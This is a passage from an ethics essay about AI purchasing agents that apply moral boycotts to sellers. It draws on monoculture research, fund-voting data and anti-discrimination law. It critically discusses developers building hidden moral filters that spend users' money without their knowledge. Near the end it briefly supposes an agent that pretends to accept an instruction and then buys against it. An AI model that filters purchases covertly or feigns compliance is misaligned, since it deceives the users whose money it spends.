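Some users clearly do choose the moral rule their agent follows. If a company advertises an app as a shopping agent for conservative Christians, or for supporters of gay rights, choosing it is a moral decision about where to spend money. A couple who download such an app have no grounds to complain when it favours firms that share those values.

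Choosing a general assistant is much weaker evidence that the buyer supports a boycott. People may pick one because it came with their phone or writes good emails, and few will study its rules about photographers. Disclosing those rules in the terms of service protects the developer legally but doesn't make the buyer's choice more deliberate.

Choosing an agent also means accepting its answers to many separate questions at once. Ten contested questions with two possible answers each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a user who wants a particular combination will probably not find an agent that offers it, however many companies compete.

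A user can still delegate the choice of which sellers to avoid. She could write, "Avoid sellers you think behave badly. I trust you to decide." The resulting sanctions are then hers in much the same way as if she had sent a trusted friend to shop for her, because she decided that someone else should judge. A general request to use good judgement about a product doesn't delegate that choice.

#### People already let shops and charities decide

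An agent that sanctions Firm A spends the user's money on a cause she may not know about. A cooperative grocer may also refuse on moral grounds to stock a supplier's products, and its customers accept the range they find, but the grocer buys the stock with its own money and bears the loss if customers leave. A charity does spend other people's money, but it asks for donations to a cause the donors know about.

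Large supermarkets are a harder comparison. They can drop a supplier without telling anyone, and customers who see full shelves won't notice. Most people tolerate this, so a defender of default sanctions can fairly ask why a developer should meet a higher standard.

The best answer is that shoppers expect different things from supermarkets and purchasing agents. They know a supermarket chooses its stock to suit its own business, whereas they rely on an agent to search on their behalf. This answer would be much weaker if people came to think of agents as shops with a limited selection.

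#### A price-and-quality default is equally unchosen

The couple didn't ask their agent to ignore Firm A's policy either. If a default must reflect the user's own judgement, a default that ignores the policy fails that test, as does one that sanctions the firm. Fink and Schubert's criticism of Hussain strengthens this objection, because a default with no moral motive can still have large social effects.

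The buyer chose neither default, and a developer should have to justify either one. But the developer can justify a price-and-quality default by pointing to the request. The couple asked for a photographer within their budget, and the agent found them one. Someone who condemns Firm A and someone who defends it can both make that request and use the result. To justify the moral default, the developer has to add a moral judgment about Firm A that one of them rejects.

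This reply weakens as more users agree. If nine in ten users condemned a policy and wanted to pay to avoid it, an agent that ignored the policy would misread what most of them meant when they asked for a good photographer. The developer could then defend the sanction as a guess about its users' wishes, without claiming authority to judge the firm, but it would need evidence that they wanted to pay to avoid the policy.

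#### Standing doesn't matter if the sanction is right

If Firm A does wrong, the photographer may deserve to lose bookings no matter who arranges it. He has little basis for demanding that only properly authorised people avoid him.

Hussain answered with the example of a rich man who bribes politicians to spend more on healthcare for the poor. The poor are better off, but he had no right to change the policy that way. MacDonald and Barry reply that the comparison is unfair because an ordinary boycott corrupts nobody. The comparison fits a hidden default somewhat better. The user trusts the developer's agent with her money, and the developer uses that trust for a purpose she hasn't approved, so she can object even if the purpose is good.

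Some wrongs are also grave enough to make questions of standing seem petty. Lechterman and colleagues discuss the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56, when Black residents of an Alabama city refused to ride its segregated buses. The authorities denied them their voting rights, so they could not be expected to wait for a vote. A reader who considers Firm A's policy a wrong of this kind will think the developer should act, and the argument from the buyer's judgement does not prove her wrong. It does give the developer a reason to doubt that its own certainty is enough to justify acting, because a developer with the opposite view could be just as certain.

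### Does the verdict depend on the reader's politics?

An argument about standing should give the same answer whichever firm the developer condemns. Hussain's conditions provide one check:

| Condition | Default against Firm A | Default against Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic liberties | Disputed: the owner pays a price for following his conscience | Disputed: the owner pays a price for choosing whom to help |
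| Common good | Met: equal access to services | Met: equal treatment regardless of race |
| No existing law on the issue | Varies: about half of US states ban such refusals | Doubtful: federal law bans racial discrimination in contracts, but may not reach gifts |
| Representative deliberation | Fails if the developer decides alone | Fails if the developer decides alone |
| Arguments for future laws | Fails unless the developer publishes its reasons | Fails unless the developer publishes its reasons |
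| Public awareness | Fails if the rule is a hidden filter | Fails if the rule is a hidden filter |

The developer fails on the same points for both firms. The difference over existing law depends on where the firm operates and doesn't consistently favour either side.

The verdicts can also be reversed. Suppose someone condemns Firm A and admires Firm B's grants, but her agent quietly avoids Firm B. If she objects that nobody asked her, a defender of Firm A can make the same objection to the opposite rule. If she objects only that the developer has the wrong moral views, her position is consistent, but she rejects the premise about standing and would accept a moral default from any developer that agreed with her.

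Stanford CDDRL's *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* raises the same problem for human buyers. If they may press companies to treat animals better, may they also press pharmacies to stop selling the morning-after pill?

Firm A turns away customers who want to hire it, while Firm B sells to everyone. That difference matters morally, and someone could reasonably want a larger penalty for Firm A, or none for Firm B. But a difference in how bad the firms' conduct is gives the developer no extra authority to spend users' money.

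A rule based on conduct alone wouldn't avoid the problem. *Sweatshop Boycotts* describes a proposal by the philosophers Tomhave and Vopat that organised boycotts should target harmful acts and never the mere expression of ideas. Their rule would protect a photographer who opposes same-sex marriage but still photographs same-sex weddings. It wouldn't settle Firm A's case, because the Supreme Court's judges disagreed about whether a similar refusal was conduct or speech.

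### What limits human boycotts

A person who joins a boycott has to hear about it, remember it while shopping, find another seller and sometimes pay more. Other buyers may not join, and some may buy more from the firm to oppose the boycott. These obstacles keep many boycotts small or short.

In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook and Instagram as part of #StopHateForProfit, a campaign against hateful content whose organisers had asked for a one-month pause. Lechterman and colleagues report that the boycott barely reduced Facebook's revenue, most of which came from small businesses outside the campaign's focus. A company that normally spent the same amount every month withheld only a twelfth of its yearly budget by pausing for one month, or less if it made up the spending later. But the campaign dominated much of the summer's business news.

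Boycotts can do more damage when switching is easy. The Ethics Centre's *Our dollar is our voice* recounts how Bud Light lost its place as the best-selling beer in the United States in 2023, after drinkers boycotted it over a promotion with the transgender personality Dylan Mulvaney. A beer drinker can usually take another brand from the same shelf at a similar price. The lost ranking shows that the boycott mattered, but it is a poor measure of how much sales fell, because a small drop is enough to lose first place if the next brand is close behind.

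In late 2025 dozens of artists removed their music from Spotify, and thousands of listeners cancelled their accounts, after learning that its chief executive had invested more than €100 million in a German military technology company. Spotify has hundreds of millions of listeners, so only a small share of them left. Leaving takes some effort, since a listener has to set up another service and may lose years of playlists.

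#### Which limits an agent removes

A moral default removes the effort of boycotting. It also doesn't depend on users' attention, because the agent applies the rule the same way to every booking, even long after newspapers have stopped covering the issue.

The cost remains, but a hidden filter stops it from discouraging anyone, because users don't see the cheaper offer they are giving up.

Counter-buying depends on how openly the agent acts. If it announces that it refuses to book Firm A, the photographer's supporters may hear about it and hire him in protest, and he could even get more work than before. If it filters him out silently, his supporters won't know to react, and those who use the same agent may be avoiding him too.

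These obstacles frustrate people with good causes, but on a contested question they also usefully screen out people who don't care much. A couple who pay $200 more and drive to the next town for a photographer have shown that the issue matters to them. Firm A loses just as much when a couple leave their agent's default setting in place, even though that doesn't show whether they care about the issue.

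Human boycotts also tend to end without anyone calling them off, because people start buying again when they stop caring or decide that the firm has changed. Lechterman and colleagues want organisers to stop once the firm meets their demands. A developer's rule needs such an ending more than a human campaign does. If Firm A changes its policy and nobody updates the developer's list, agents will keep avoiding a photographer who now serves every couple.

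## Is uniform treatment wrong in itself?

Suppose two photographers each lose 18% of their bookings because of their wedding policies. The first loses them because many couples separately decide to hire someone else, and the second because one developer's rule makes its agents pass him over. Suppose also that all these couples approve of the sanction, so no money is withheld against its owner's wishes. If the second photographer has a complaint that the first lacks, it must be that one rule produced all the decisions.

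Researchers have debated this question mainly in relation to hiring. They call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

### The exclusion objection

If one employer rejects an applicant for an odd reason, she can apply to another, who probably won't reject her for the same reason. But if every employer uses the same screening software, that reason will count against her everywhere. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call this "systemic exclusion". According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), they consider it unfair even when the software is accurate overall.

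Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, devised a measure of this overlap, which they call outcome homogenization:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the failures were unrelated

The expected share is the product of the systems' failure rates. If two lenders each turn down 10% of applicants for unrelated reasons, about 1% of applicants will be turned down by both. If the actual figure is 4%, the measure is 4% divided by 1%, or 4.

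The measure separates overlap from the number of failures, so it can be high even when few people are affected. Suppose two developers both refuse every photographer with Firm A's policy and no others. If 1% of photographers have the policy, the measure is 0.01 ÷ 0.01² = 100. If half have it, the measure is 2, although the rule excludes fifty times as many businesses.

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems with shared components to fail the same people, and their experiments partly confirmed this. In one set, they trained models on census records to predict outcomes such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. Some groups of models learned from the same people's records, and others from the records of different people in the same population. Sharing records generally, though not always, increased the overlap in whom the models failed. Error rates stayed almost identical, so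 checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups.

Sharing a model had less predictable effects. On a task with photographs of faces, models trained from scratch overlapped more than models built on CLIP, a large image model, the opposite of what the researchers expected. For both photographs and text, adding a simple classifier to an unchanged shared model produced more overlap than retraining the whole model. These models were much smaller than those behind today's purchasing agents, and they weren't following written rules. Still, the results suggest that two shopping apps built on one model won't necessarily reject the same sellers, unless both apps also have the same written rule.

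#### How much exclusion is too much?

Bommasani and colleagues think only some overlaps are harmful. Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they argue that people need access to work, education and credit to live as equals. Losing all such opportunities is the special harm of exclusion, and losing most of them may be, but losing one is not. By this standard, a photographer who keeps 82% of his bookings hasn't been excluded. He would come closer to exclusion if agents made nearly all bookings and every developer adopted the rule. Even then he could take up other work or drop his policy, although if he holds it as a matter of faith, he may not see dropping it as a real option.

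Jain and colleagues use Joseph Fishkin's theory of "bottlenecks". A bottleneck is a decision point that people must pass to reach an opportunity. Its severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it limits access. In the loss formula, a, c and k determine how much of the firm's trade the rule reaches, while r reflects how strict the rule is. Fishkin judges severity separately from legitimacy, and thinks a severe bottleneck often violates equal opportunity even when it is well justified. On this view, a developer whose rule closed the whole market to Firm A would need to do more than show that the firm's policy is wrong.

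### The reply from hiring

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) answer the exclusion objection by arguing that sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people are excluded. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether the employers use a single algorithm or ninety different ones. An employer whose first choice has already taken another job moves down its list, so an applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by another.

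They illustrate this with three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cleo, and two employers. The employers choose in turn, each hiring one person, and every possible ranking of the candidates is equally likely.

If the employers share a ranking, there are six possible orders. Cleo comes last in two of them, so her chance of being left without a job is one in three.

If they rank separately, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. Cleo now misses out in two ways:

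- The first employer ranks Ana top (two of its six orders) and the second ranks Ben above Cleo (three of its six orders). That gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- The first employer ranks Ben top and the second ranks Ana above Cleo, which gives another 6 pairs.

She gets no job in 12 of 36 cases, which is again one in three. With separate rankings, she can end up jobless even when both employers rank her second, because the first may hire Ana and the second Ben.

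Using different algorithms doesn't reliably protect groups either. If no algorithm ranks a whole group at the bottom, one shared algorithm can't exclude all of it, but several different algorithms together could. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result changes if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. A shared algorithm is then certain to exclude one whole group, while with different algorithms someone from every group may still find work. A moral default resembles the extreme-bias case, because it deliberately ranks every firm with the contested policy at the bottom.

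### From jobs to bookings

The reply works only if the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan concede that if employers hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, more people would find work under variety. They set this aside for hiring because it would mean that variety creates jobs. But a sanction does work like a threshold, because an agent that refuses photographers with Firm A's policy has no quota to fill. It may refuse none of the photographers in a town or all of them.

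Consider three equally good photographers and two developers whose agents each make 30 bookings a year. The first photographer is Firm A. The second reserves its apprenticeship for Black trainees, and the third has no contested policy. Agents divide their bookings equally among the photographers they don't refuse:

| Sanctions | Firm A | Second photographer | Third photographer |
|---|---|---|---|
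| None | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Both developers sanction Firm A | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| One sanctions Firm A, the other sanctions the second photographer | 15 | 15 | 30 |

In both of the last two rows, each developer sanctions one photographer. If a studio needs 12 bookings to stay open, Firm A closes when the developers agree, and all three studios stay open when the developers disagree. The number of excluded firms therefore depends on whether the developers agree, so this part of the exclusion objection still holds.

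Part of Hedden and Raghavan's reply also holds. Couples make 60 bookings in every row, so the other photographers gain whatever Firm A loses. Moving from a shared rule to two different rules gives Firm A 15 more bookings and the second photographer 15 fewer. He could reasonably ask why he should lose business so that sanctions fall more evenly.

#### When agents agree without a moral rule

Agents can also concentrate their purchases without judging anyone's conduct. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to a single carrier. It is hard to believe that the agents wronged the other 19 just by agreeing on which carrier offered the best combination of price and reliability, but that would follow if uniform treatment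 were wrong in itself.

The concentration didn't last, because the favourite ran out of capacity and raised its price. In one run, its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12% within the month. Carriers that had started with no reviews won work as a result. Firm A could pick up such overflow under a ranking penalty, but not under a filter.

Ezaki and colleagues also tested a mixture of GPT, Claude and Gemini agents. They found no clear fall in concentration, partly because the three models tended to favour the same carrier. The test used smaller versions of the models and had too few runs to rule out a modest effect, but it suggests that having several developers in a market doesn't guarantee variety.

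#### Would a random sanction be fairer?

If uniform treatment were wrong in itself, a developer could fix the problem by having each agent decide at random whether to sanction Firm A, but few people would think this fairer. The firm would still lose as much on average because of a judgment that might be mistaken, and whether it got a booking would depend on luck.

Creel favours randomness in hiring as a way to reduce systemic exclusion. The case for it is stronger there because several applicants may be equally good and somebody has to miss out, whereas no photographer has to lose a booking over a policy.

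So the second photographer at the start of this section has no extra complaint merely because a single rule caused his loss. He may object that he faced a bigger gamble before the developer decided, or that the developer had no authority to decide. Uniform treatment becomes a more serious problem when it leaves a firm with too few other buyers to survive.

### Many judges or one

A different objection to monoculture is that it leads to worse decisions. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, described earlier, two employers can both do worse by sharing an algorithm that is more accurate than their own evaluators. The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that, if one employer uses it, the other would do equally well with the algorithm or with its own evaluator.

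Suppose both employers use this algorithm. If one switched back to its own evaluator, it would do equally well. If its rival then switched back too, the first employer would do better, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both would therefore gain if both switched back. If the algorithm were slightly more accurate, each employer would strictly prefer it whatever the other did, but both would still be worse off than if neither used it.

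The proof also requires the algorithm to be more accurate than the evaluators at that balancing point. Kleinberg and Raghavan guarantee this by assuming that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, either ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. Under this assumption, an employer choosing second does better with an independent ranking than with the next candidate on a shared ranking, unless the shared ranking is more accurate.

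This result doesn't carry over to moral verdicts, because verdicts don't run out. One agent's judgement that Firm A does wrong leaves every other agent free to reach the same judgement. The more general idea that independent judges bring more information does carry over, and the correlation between them, ρ, determines how much they bring:

effective number of independent judgements = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

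The equivalent numbers in the earlier table come from setting the variance formula equal to p(1−p)/n, the variance for n independent decisions, and solving for n. For a million agents at ρ = 0.1, n is about 10.

People don't judge independently either. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring managers share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates. If a million shoppers' moral views had a correlation of 0.01, they would amount to about 100 independent judgements. Replacing them with one rule would lose about 99 independent judgements, which is still a large loss but far smaller than losing nearly a million.

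#### If there is a right answer

Suppose there is a correct answer to whether buyers should penalise Firm A, and each independent judge has a 60% chance of reaching it. A majority of eleven judges will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of a million almost always. This is Condorcet's jury theorem. But if the judges share a prejudice that makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

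But each purchasing agent acts on its own verdict instead of voting with the others. As in the earlier comparison of one decision with a million, variety makes the result less extreme but leaves the average number of mistaken refusals the same. Variety makes the decision more accurate only if someone collects the verdicts and acts on them.

A developer could do that and still end up with a single rule. Hedden and Raghavan simulated employers choosing among 1,000 candidates. The employers made the best hires when they averaged all their separate estimates into one shared ranking. They did slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worst when all of them relied on one ordinary estimate. Averaging requires many independent judgements, which Hedden and Raghavan doubt would always be practical to collect. If there is a right answer, this objection applies to a rule written by one small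 team, but a rule that draws on many people's separate judgements may do better than leaving every agent to judge for itself.

#### If there are several reasonable answers

Kleinberg and Raghavan define accuracy as closeness to a true ranking. If people can reasonably reach different conclusions about Firm A, there may be no true answer for a rule to be close to.

Pooling then makes less sense. Suppose 30% of a panel would pay $500 to avoid Firm A and 70% would pay nothing. The average penalty is $150, which nobody on the panel supports. It could serve as a political compromise, but it isn't a better estimate of anything.

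Something similar can happen even with factual questions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "Rashomon effect", in which many equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same person. An employer that picks one of these models decides the outcome for some applicants without any gain in accuracy. Similarly, a developer that picks one reasonable moral answer for everyone loses variety without gaining accuracy.

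Fishkin's theory favours variety among agents. Jain and colleagues list its principles as including a plurality of values and a plurality of authorities to decide what is valuable and how people may reach it. If agents followed different reasonable views, some would refuse Firm A and others would book it. But critics of the firm can also appeal to the theory, because two women who want to marry in a town where most photographers decline same-sex weddings also face a severe bottleneck, and sanctions might ease it.

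### What one rule offers

The most obvious benefit of uniform treatment is consistency. Suppose photographers in two towns have the same policy, and a video of one of them turning a couple away spreads online. A human boycott may ruin him and leave the other untouched, while agents with a shared rule would treat both alike. This matters most if the penalty is deserved, since it seems unfair to punish only the photographer who happened to be filmed. If the penalty is undeserved, the shared rule wrongs both photographers instead of one.

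A shared rule is also easier to plan around. A photographer can read it before settling on a policy and estimate what the policy would cost him. Rules from ten developers would be harder to follow and might conflict. One might penalise a firm for running a scheme like Firm B's, and another for doing nothing to help disadvantaged founders.

Mistakes may also be easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan note that when every employer uses the same algorithm, discrimination may be easier to detect and remove, because outcomes depend directly on one ranking. If a developer publishes its rule on wedding photographers, critics know what to challenge, and a correction reaches every agent at once. A hidden filter has neither benefit. Until the rule is corrected, however, the error affects every agent.

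#### Learning when everyone does the same thing

Hedden and Raghavan think the best objection to monoculture may be that it discourages exploration. They model people choosing repeatedly between two options, each with an unknown probability of success. Everyone picks whichever option has done better so far. If the better option happens to do badly at the start, people may abandon it and never learn that it is better.

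In one version, everyone sees all earlier results. In the other, separate groups see only their own members' results, so a group can keep trying an option that another group has abandoned. Over 1,000 choices, the evidence from separate groups identified the better option more often, and the advantage grew with the number of groups. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that separate groups do better whenever the series of choices is long enough.

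Unlike a slot machine, a moral verdict has no payoff to observe, so the model can't show that variety leads to moral truth. But people's views on sanctions depend partly on facts we can learn from experience, such as whether firms drop their policies under pressure or only hide them. If every agent applies the same sanction, it is harder to tell which changes the sanction caused.

A price-and-quality default has the same drawback if every developer adopts it, because nobody finds out what a sanction would have done. This lost chance to learn is therefore a reason against making either default universal.

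A little variation may provide enough exploration. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that people with different tastes, or a minority who ignore recommendations, can provide much of what a group needs. In the worked example, 10% of users change the default, and their purchases would show whether couples who book Firm A are satisfied. They would show much less about whether sanctions change firms' behaviour, because Firm A responds to its total sales and can't respond separately to each group of users. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar towns where agents followed different rules.

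## What it costs to leave every choice to users

A developer that doesn't want to judge Firm A could have its agent apply no moral rule to sellers unless the user sets one. A user who objects to Firm A can tell the agent to skip photographers who turn away same-sex couples, and a user who objects to Firm B's grants can tell it to avoid retailers that run such programmes.

Leaving every choice to users still requires a default, because the agent has to book somebody for users who say nothing. Under this policy, it chooses on price and quality unless the user changes the setting. The developer could make every user answer before the first purchase, but it would still have to decide what happens when someone presses "skip".

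The developer also decides which settings to offer and how to word them. A menu with a checkbox for Firm A's policy but none for Firm B's would favour one side even if the developer left every box unticked by default.

### Buyers who agree but never act

Leaving the choice to users is worse for the people a seller's conduct harms. In the worked example, Firm A, the photographer, keeps the 4.8% of its sales that comes from users who condemn its policy but would never act on their own. It loses only 1.2% of its sales, so it has little reason to accept the next same-sex couple.

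Some of these users would book Firm A anyway because it is cheaper, but others would have used the setting if they had known about it or got round to it. Fund managers have run the closest real-world test of how many people use such an option.

### What fund investors did with a similar choice

An index fund holds shares in hundreds of companies for its investors. Those shares carry votes on matters such as directors, executive pay and environmental proposals. The fund manager has traditionally cast all of them, so one manager's policy determined how the shares held for millions of savers were voted. Several large US managers now let investors choose how to vote their part of the fund. *The Emergence of Pass-Through Voting and Its Implications for Shareholder Stewardship* (Gomtsian and Gosling, 2026) describes how this "pass-through voting" gives investors more control over decisions they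 used to delegate.

In the programme Vanguard began in 2023, investors pick one of a few voting policies, and the fund follows it when casting their share of the votes. The figures below combine Vanguard (2025), which covers the first three years, with the results in Vanguard (2026), published that September. The 2026 number of eligible investors comes from Vanguard's *Investor Choice* page.

| Year | Investors who could choose | Investors who chose | Take-up |
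|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 400,000 | 6,800 | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 2 million | 40,000 | 2.0% |
| 2025 | 4 million | 82,000 | 2.1% |
| 2026 | about 22 million | 507,000 | 2.3% |

Take-up of Vanguard's programme hardly changed over the year. Vanguard stressed in its announcement that participation had grown more than sixfold, but the number of eligible people had grown more than fivefold. In a Vanguard survey, 57% of investors had said they were interested in programmes of this kind, though some of them may not have held an eligible fund or known that the programme existed.

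Making the choice easier seems to increase participation. In 2025, people who held their funds directly with Vanguard could choose a policy inside their account, and those who did held about 9% of that group's eligible money. For money held through other firms, the share was about 1.5%, judging from the published totals. Part of the difference may be that Vanguard's direct customers pay more attention to their investments.

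Take-up is much higher at BlackRock, where clients were using the choice for $923 billion of $3.96 trillion in eligible assets, or 23%, in June 2026. But BlackRock opened its programme to institutions first, and a pension fund can pay staff to study voting policies. Individual investors were added later, through a single US fund. According to BlackRock's *U.S. Retail Program FAQs* (2026), these investors receive a survey by email or post and can choose among eight policies, including BlackRock's own.

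#### The votes of people who didn't choose

When investors don't choose a voting policy, Vanguard's funds vote their shares under the funds' own policy. BlackRock's stewardship team did the same for individual investors in its 2024 pilot, according to Markets Media's *BlackRock Expands Voting Choice for Retail Shareholders for First Time*. BlackRock describes relying on its judgement as "itself a choice and a deliberate decision by the client". That may be true of a pension fund whose trustees discussed it, but it isn't true of someone who deleted the survey without reading it.

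Among the Vanguard money whose owners did choose in 2026, the selections were:

| Voting policy | Share of participating money |
|---|---|
| Follow the company board's recommendations | 38% |
| Follow the fund's own policy | 28% |
| Put shareholder wealth first, and reject social or environmental proposals that don't directly add revenue | 22% |
| Support more disclosure on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues | 12% |
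| Copy the split of other shareholders' votes | 1% |

Participating investors held $151 billion of roughly $4 trillion in eligible assets. More than a quarter of that $151 billion stayed under the voting policy that would have applied anyway, so the programme changed the policy for less than 3% of eligible assets.

Early choices can also be a poor guide to what everyone else wants. In 2023 the ESG policy attracted 45% of participating money, partly because one of the three eligible funds was an ESG fund. By 2026, with 32 funds in the programme, the policy's share had fallen to 12%. A developer that used the first few thousand users' moral settings to guess what users who hadn't chosen wanted could be similarly misled.

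Even fewer people might use a moral setting for shopping, because avoiding Firm A costs a couple $200, while a vote costs an investor nothing. But many people care more about a photographer who turns couples away than about who sits on a company's board. If take-up matched Vanguard's 2.3% and everyone who used the setting avoided Firm A, the firm would lose less than 0.5% of its sales.

Nearly 80 retirement plan sponsors, mostly employers, chose a Vanguard policy on behalf of plans with more than a million members. For members who took no part in that decision, the sponsor's choice is another default. Something similar could happen if companies or schools set moral rules for the purchasing agents their staff use.

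*Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) identifies another drawback. In its economic model, letting investors vote for themselves helps when they all want the same thing, because the result draws on what each of them knows. When they want different things or information is expensive, voting for themselves can leave them worse off, partly because the fund manager has less reason to research the vote. A developer might likewise see little reason to check photographers' policies if only 2% of users want to know. The rules those users set would then often miss the firms they wanted to avoid.

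### The cost of asking every time

The agent could ask users when the issue comes up instead of waiting for them to find a setting. It might say, "This photographer doesn't take same-sex weddings. Book him anyway?" Most couples planning a wedding would probably read the question. But if a household makes 20 purchases a week and one in ten is from a seller with a contested policy, it would have to answer about 100 such questions a year.

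People who face that many questions may start pressing "yes" to make them go away, as many do with cookie notices. Their answers would then reveal little about their views, but the developer could still claim that users had decided for themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission has criticised websites that repeat a request until tired users give in, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, a study of how AI models handle advertising.

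But one answer can cover many decisions. In 2025, the policies that Vanguard's investors picked directed votes on nearly 14,000 items at 1,300 company meetings. An agent could likewise ask a user once about Firm A's kind of policy and remember the answer. Such a broad setting saves her time, but it matches her views less closely if she wants to treat a wedding photographer differently from a passport photographer.

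### A record of what users believe

If an agent is to remember a user's choices, somebody has to store them. A list of the sellers a person wants to avoid can reveal her religion or politics, and may lead others to guess her sexual orientation, rightly or wrongly. If hackers stole the settings of a popular agent, they would have a record of the beliefs of millions of people.

European law treats such information as sensitive. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and data about sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception is the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban also covers data that reveal sexual orientation only indirectly. A developer would therefore be unwise to rely on a general "I agree"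 at sign-up, and would probably need to ask separately before storing a user's moral settings.

Bartholomew points out that many shoppers are already unwilling to give AI platforms sensitive personal information. A gay man who isn't out in his town may have good reason to avoid photographers like Firm A and equally good reason not to write that preference down.

A developer that sets a moral default against Firm A and lets users switch it off also gets a record of everyone who did. Those users may be more exposed, because the record shows that they rejected the company's own view. Only a rule that nobody can change creates no such record. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the settings on the user's own device, or by letting her give an instruction for one purchase and then deleting it.

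### Sorting customers by politics

Suppose 10% of users tell their agents to avoid photographers who decline same-sex weddings, and another 10% tell theirs to avoid photographers who accept them. No photographer can then keep every customer. Some will stop publishing their policies. Others will advertise to one side, including some who had never thought of their business as political. Over time, neighbours who disagree may stop buying from the same people, which was one of Hussain's worries about ethical consumerism.

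Fund investors show some sign of sorting. In 2026, 38% of Vanguard's participating account holders under 30 picked the ESG voting policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80. In 2025, holders of Vanguard's ESG fund, who had already chosen a product for its values, put 80% of their participating money under that policy, compared with 18% across all the funds.

User settings would split the market only if many people used them, and Vanguard's take-up suggests that few would. A critic therefore can't easily argue both that user choice leaves Firm A unpunished because nobody touches the settings, and that the settings will split the market. Moral defaults could also split the market. If one developer penalised Firm A and a rival penalised Firm B, users might choose an agent for its politics and then make all their purchases through it.

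### When the user asks the agent to discriminate

The hardest instruction for a developer committed to user choice is "Don't buy from Black-owned shops," or the same instruction about Jewish-owned or Muslim-owned shops. The user has made a deliberate choice about her own money, so the argument from the buyer's judgement gives the developer no reason to interfere.

Without an agent, a shopper who wants to avoid Muslim-owned shops has to find out who owns each one. An agent could check every seller in seconds, which makes the prejudice easier to act on. Suppose a Muslim-owned shop makes 40% of its sales through agents, and 30% of the agents' users in its town tell them to avoid such shops. If every agent obeys, the shop loses 12% of its sales. With finances like Firm A's, its yearly profit would fall from $5,000 to $200, even though no developer had set a default against it.

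Most people would want the developer to refuse, but it is hard to explain how a developer that refuses can still claim to leave moral choices to users.

#### What the developer is neutral about

No developer is neutral on every moral question. An agent that refuses to buy stolen goods, for example, acts on a moral view. The narrower claim worth defending is that the developer takes no side on contested discrimination questions. An agent can refuse a user's instruction to avoid Jewish-owned shops without contradicting that claim, because following such an instruction isn't a contested question under the test proposed earlier.

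The instruction fails the test's third condition. It gives the owners' interests less weight because of who they are, and it further disadvantages a group that has suffered exclusion. It also demeans the owners, whatever the user's private reasons, because the Nazi party's national boycott of Jewish businesses in Germany in April 1933 affects what such an instruction means. Unlike Firm A, the user can't claim to object only to a ceremony.

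The developer stays neutral on contested questions by leaving them to users, but it decides a few settled ones itself. That is a moral judgement, and the developer should say so rather than claim to have no moral views. A user who wanted an agent that obeyed every lawful instruction can fairly complain if the developer promised her one.

Anti-discrimination laws mostly bind businesses, and a shopper who avoids a shop because of its owner's race rarely leaves any evidence. An instruction to an agent, however, is a written record, and a company carries it out. Section 1981, the statute in the Fearless Fund case, protects people of all races in making contracts, so a court might apply it when a user tells an agent to avoid sellers of a particular race. A developer would take a risk by assuming either that the law requires the agent to refuse or that it permits the agent to obey.

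#### Refusing to help and punishing a seller

Refusing the instruction affects sellers differently from sanctioning Firm A. The user is asking the agent to apply a penalty, m in the scoring formula, to every shop whose owner belongs to a certain group. If the agent refuses, m stays at zero, the shops compete on price, quality and fit, and no seller loses a sale because the developer disapproves of it. A moral default against Firm A makes m positive and takes bookings away from the firm.

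If a user tells an agent to avoid Jewish-owned shops and it refuses openly, she keeps control of her money. If it pretended to agree and then ordered from a Jewish-owned shop, it would be spending her money against her instruction. The agent should tell her that it refuses before it buys anything, so that she can shop without it.

The developer's position resembles the photographer's, which is awkward for a defender of Firm A. The photographer offers to serve gay clients in other ways but won't take part in a ceremony he thinks is wrong, much as the developer serves every user but won't take part in a purchase it thinks is wrong. Each can add that it would refuse the same request from anyone. If not wanting to take part excuses the developer, it seems to count for something in the photographer's case too.

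Because of this resemblance, the developer can't justify its refusal just by claiming a right not to take part. It has to defend the judgement behind the refusal. The user wants help to exclude people from trade because of their race or religion, while the two women want photographs of their wedding. Someone who thinks this difference is decisive can support the developer and condemn Firm A. The developer's refusal is also open to support from people who think the photographer's conscience deserves respect, because a firm can respect a customer's conscience without acting for her.

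#### Instructions near the line

Many instructions will be harder to classify. A distinction between what sellers do and who they are settles some of them:

| Instruction | What the agent could do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid photographers who decline same-sex weddings | Follow it | It concerns a contested policy |
| Avoid Christian photographers | Refuse | Many of them serve every couple |
| Avoid retailers whose grants are only for Black founders | Follow it | It concerns a contested policy |
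| Avoid Black-owned retailers | Refuse | It concerns the owner's race |
| Buy only halal meat | Follow it | It concerns the product |
| Avoid shops that close on Saturdays | Follow it, unless the purpose is clear | She may want to collect her order on a Saturday, or may be trying to avoid observant Jewish owners |

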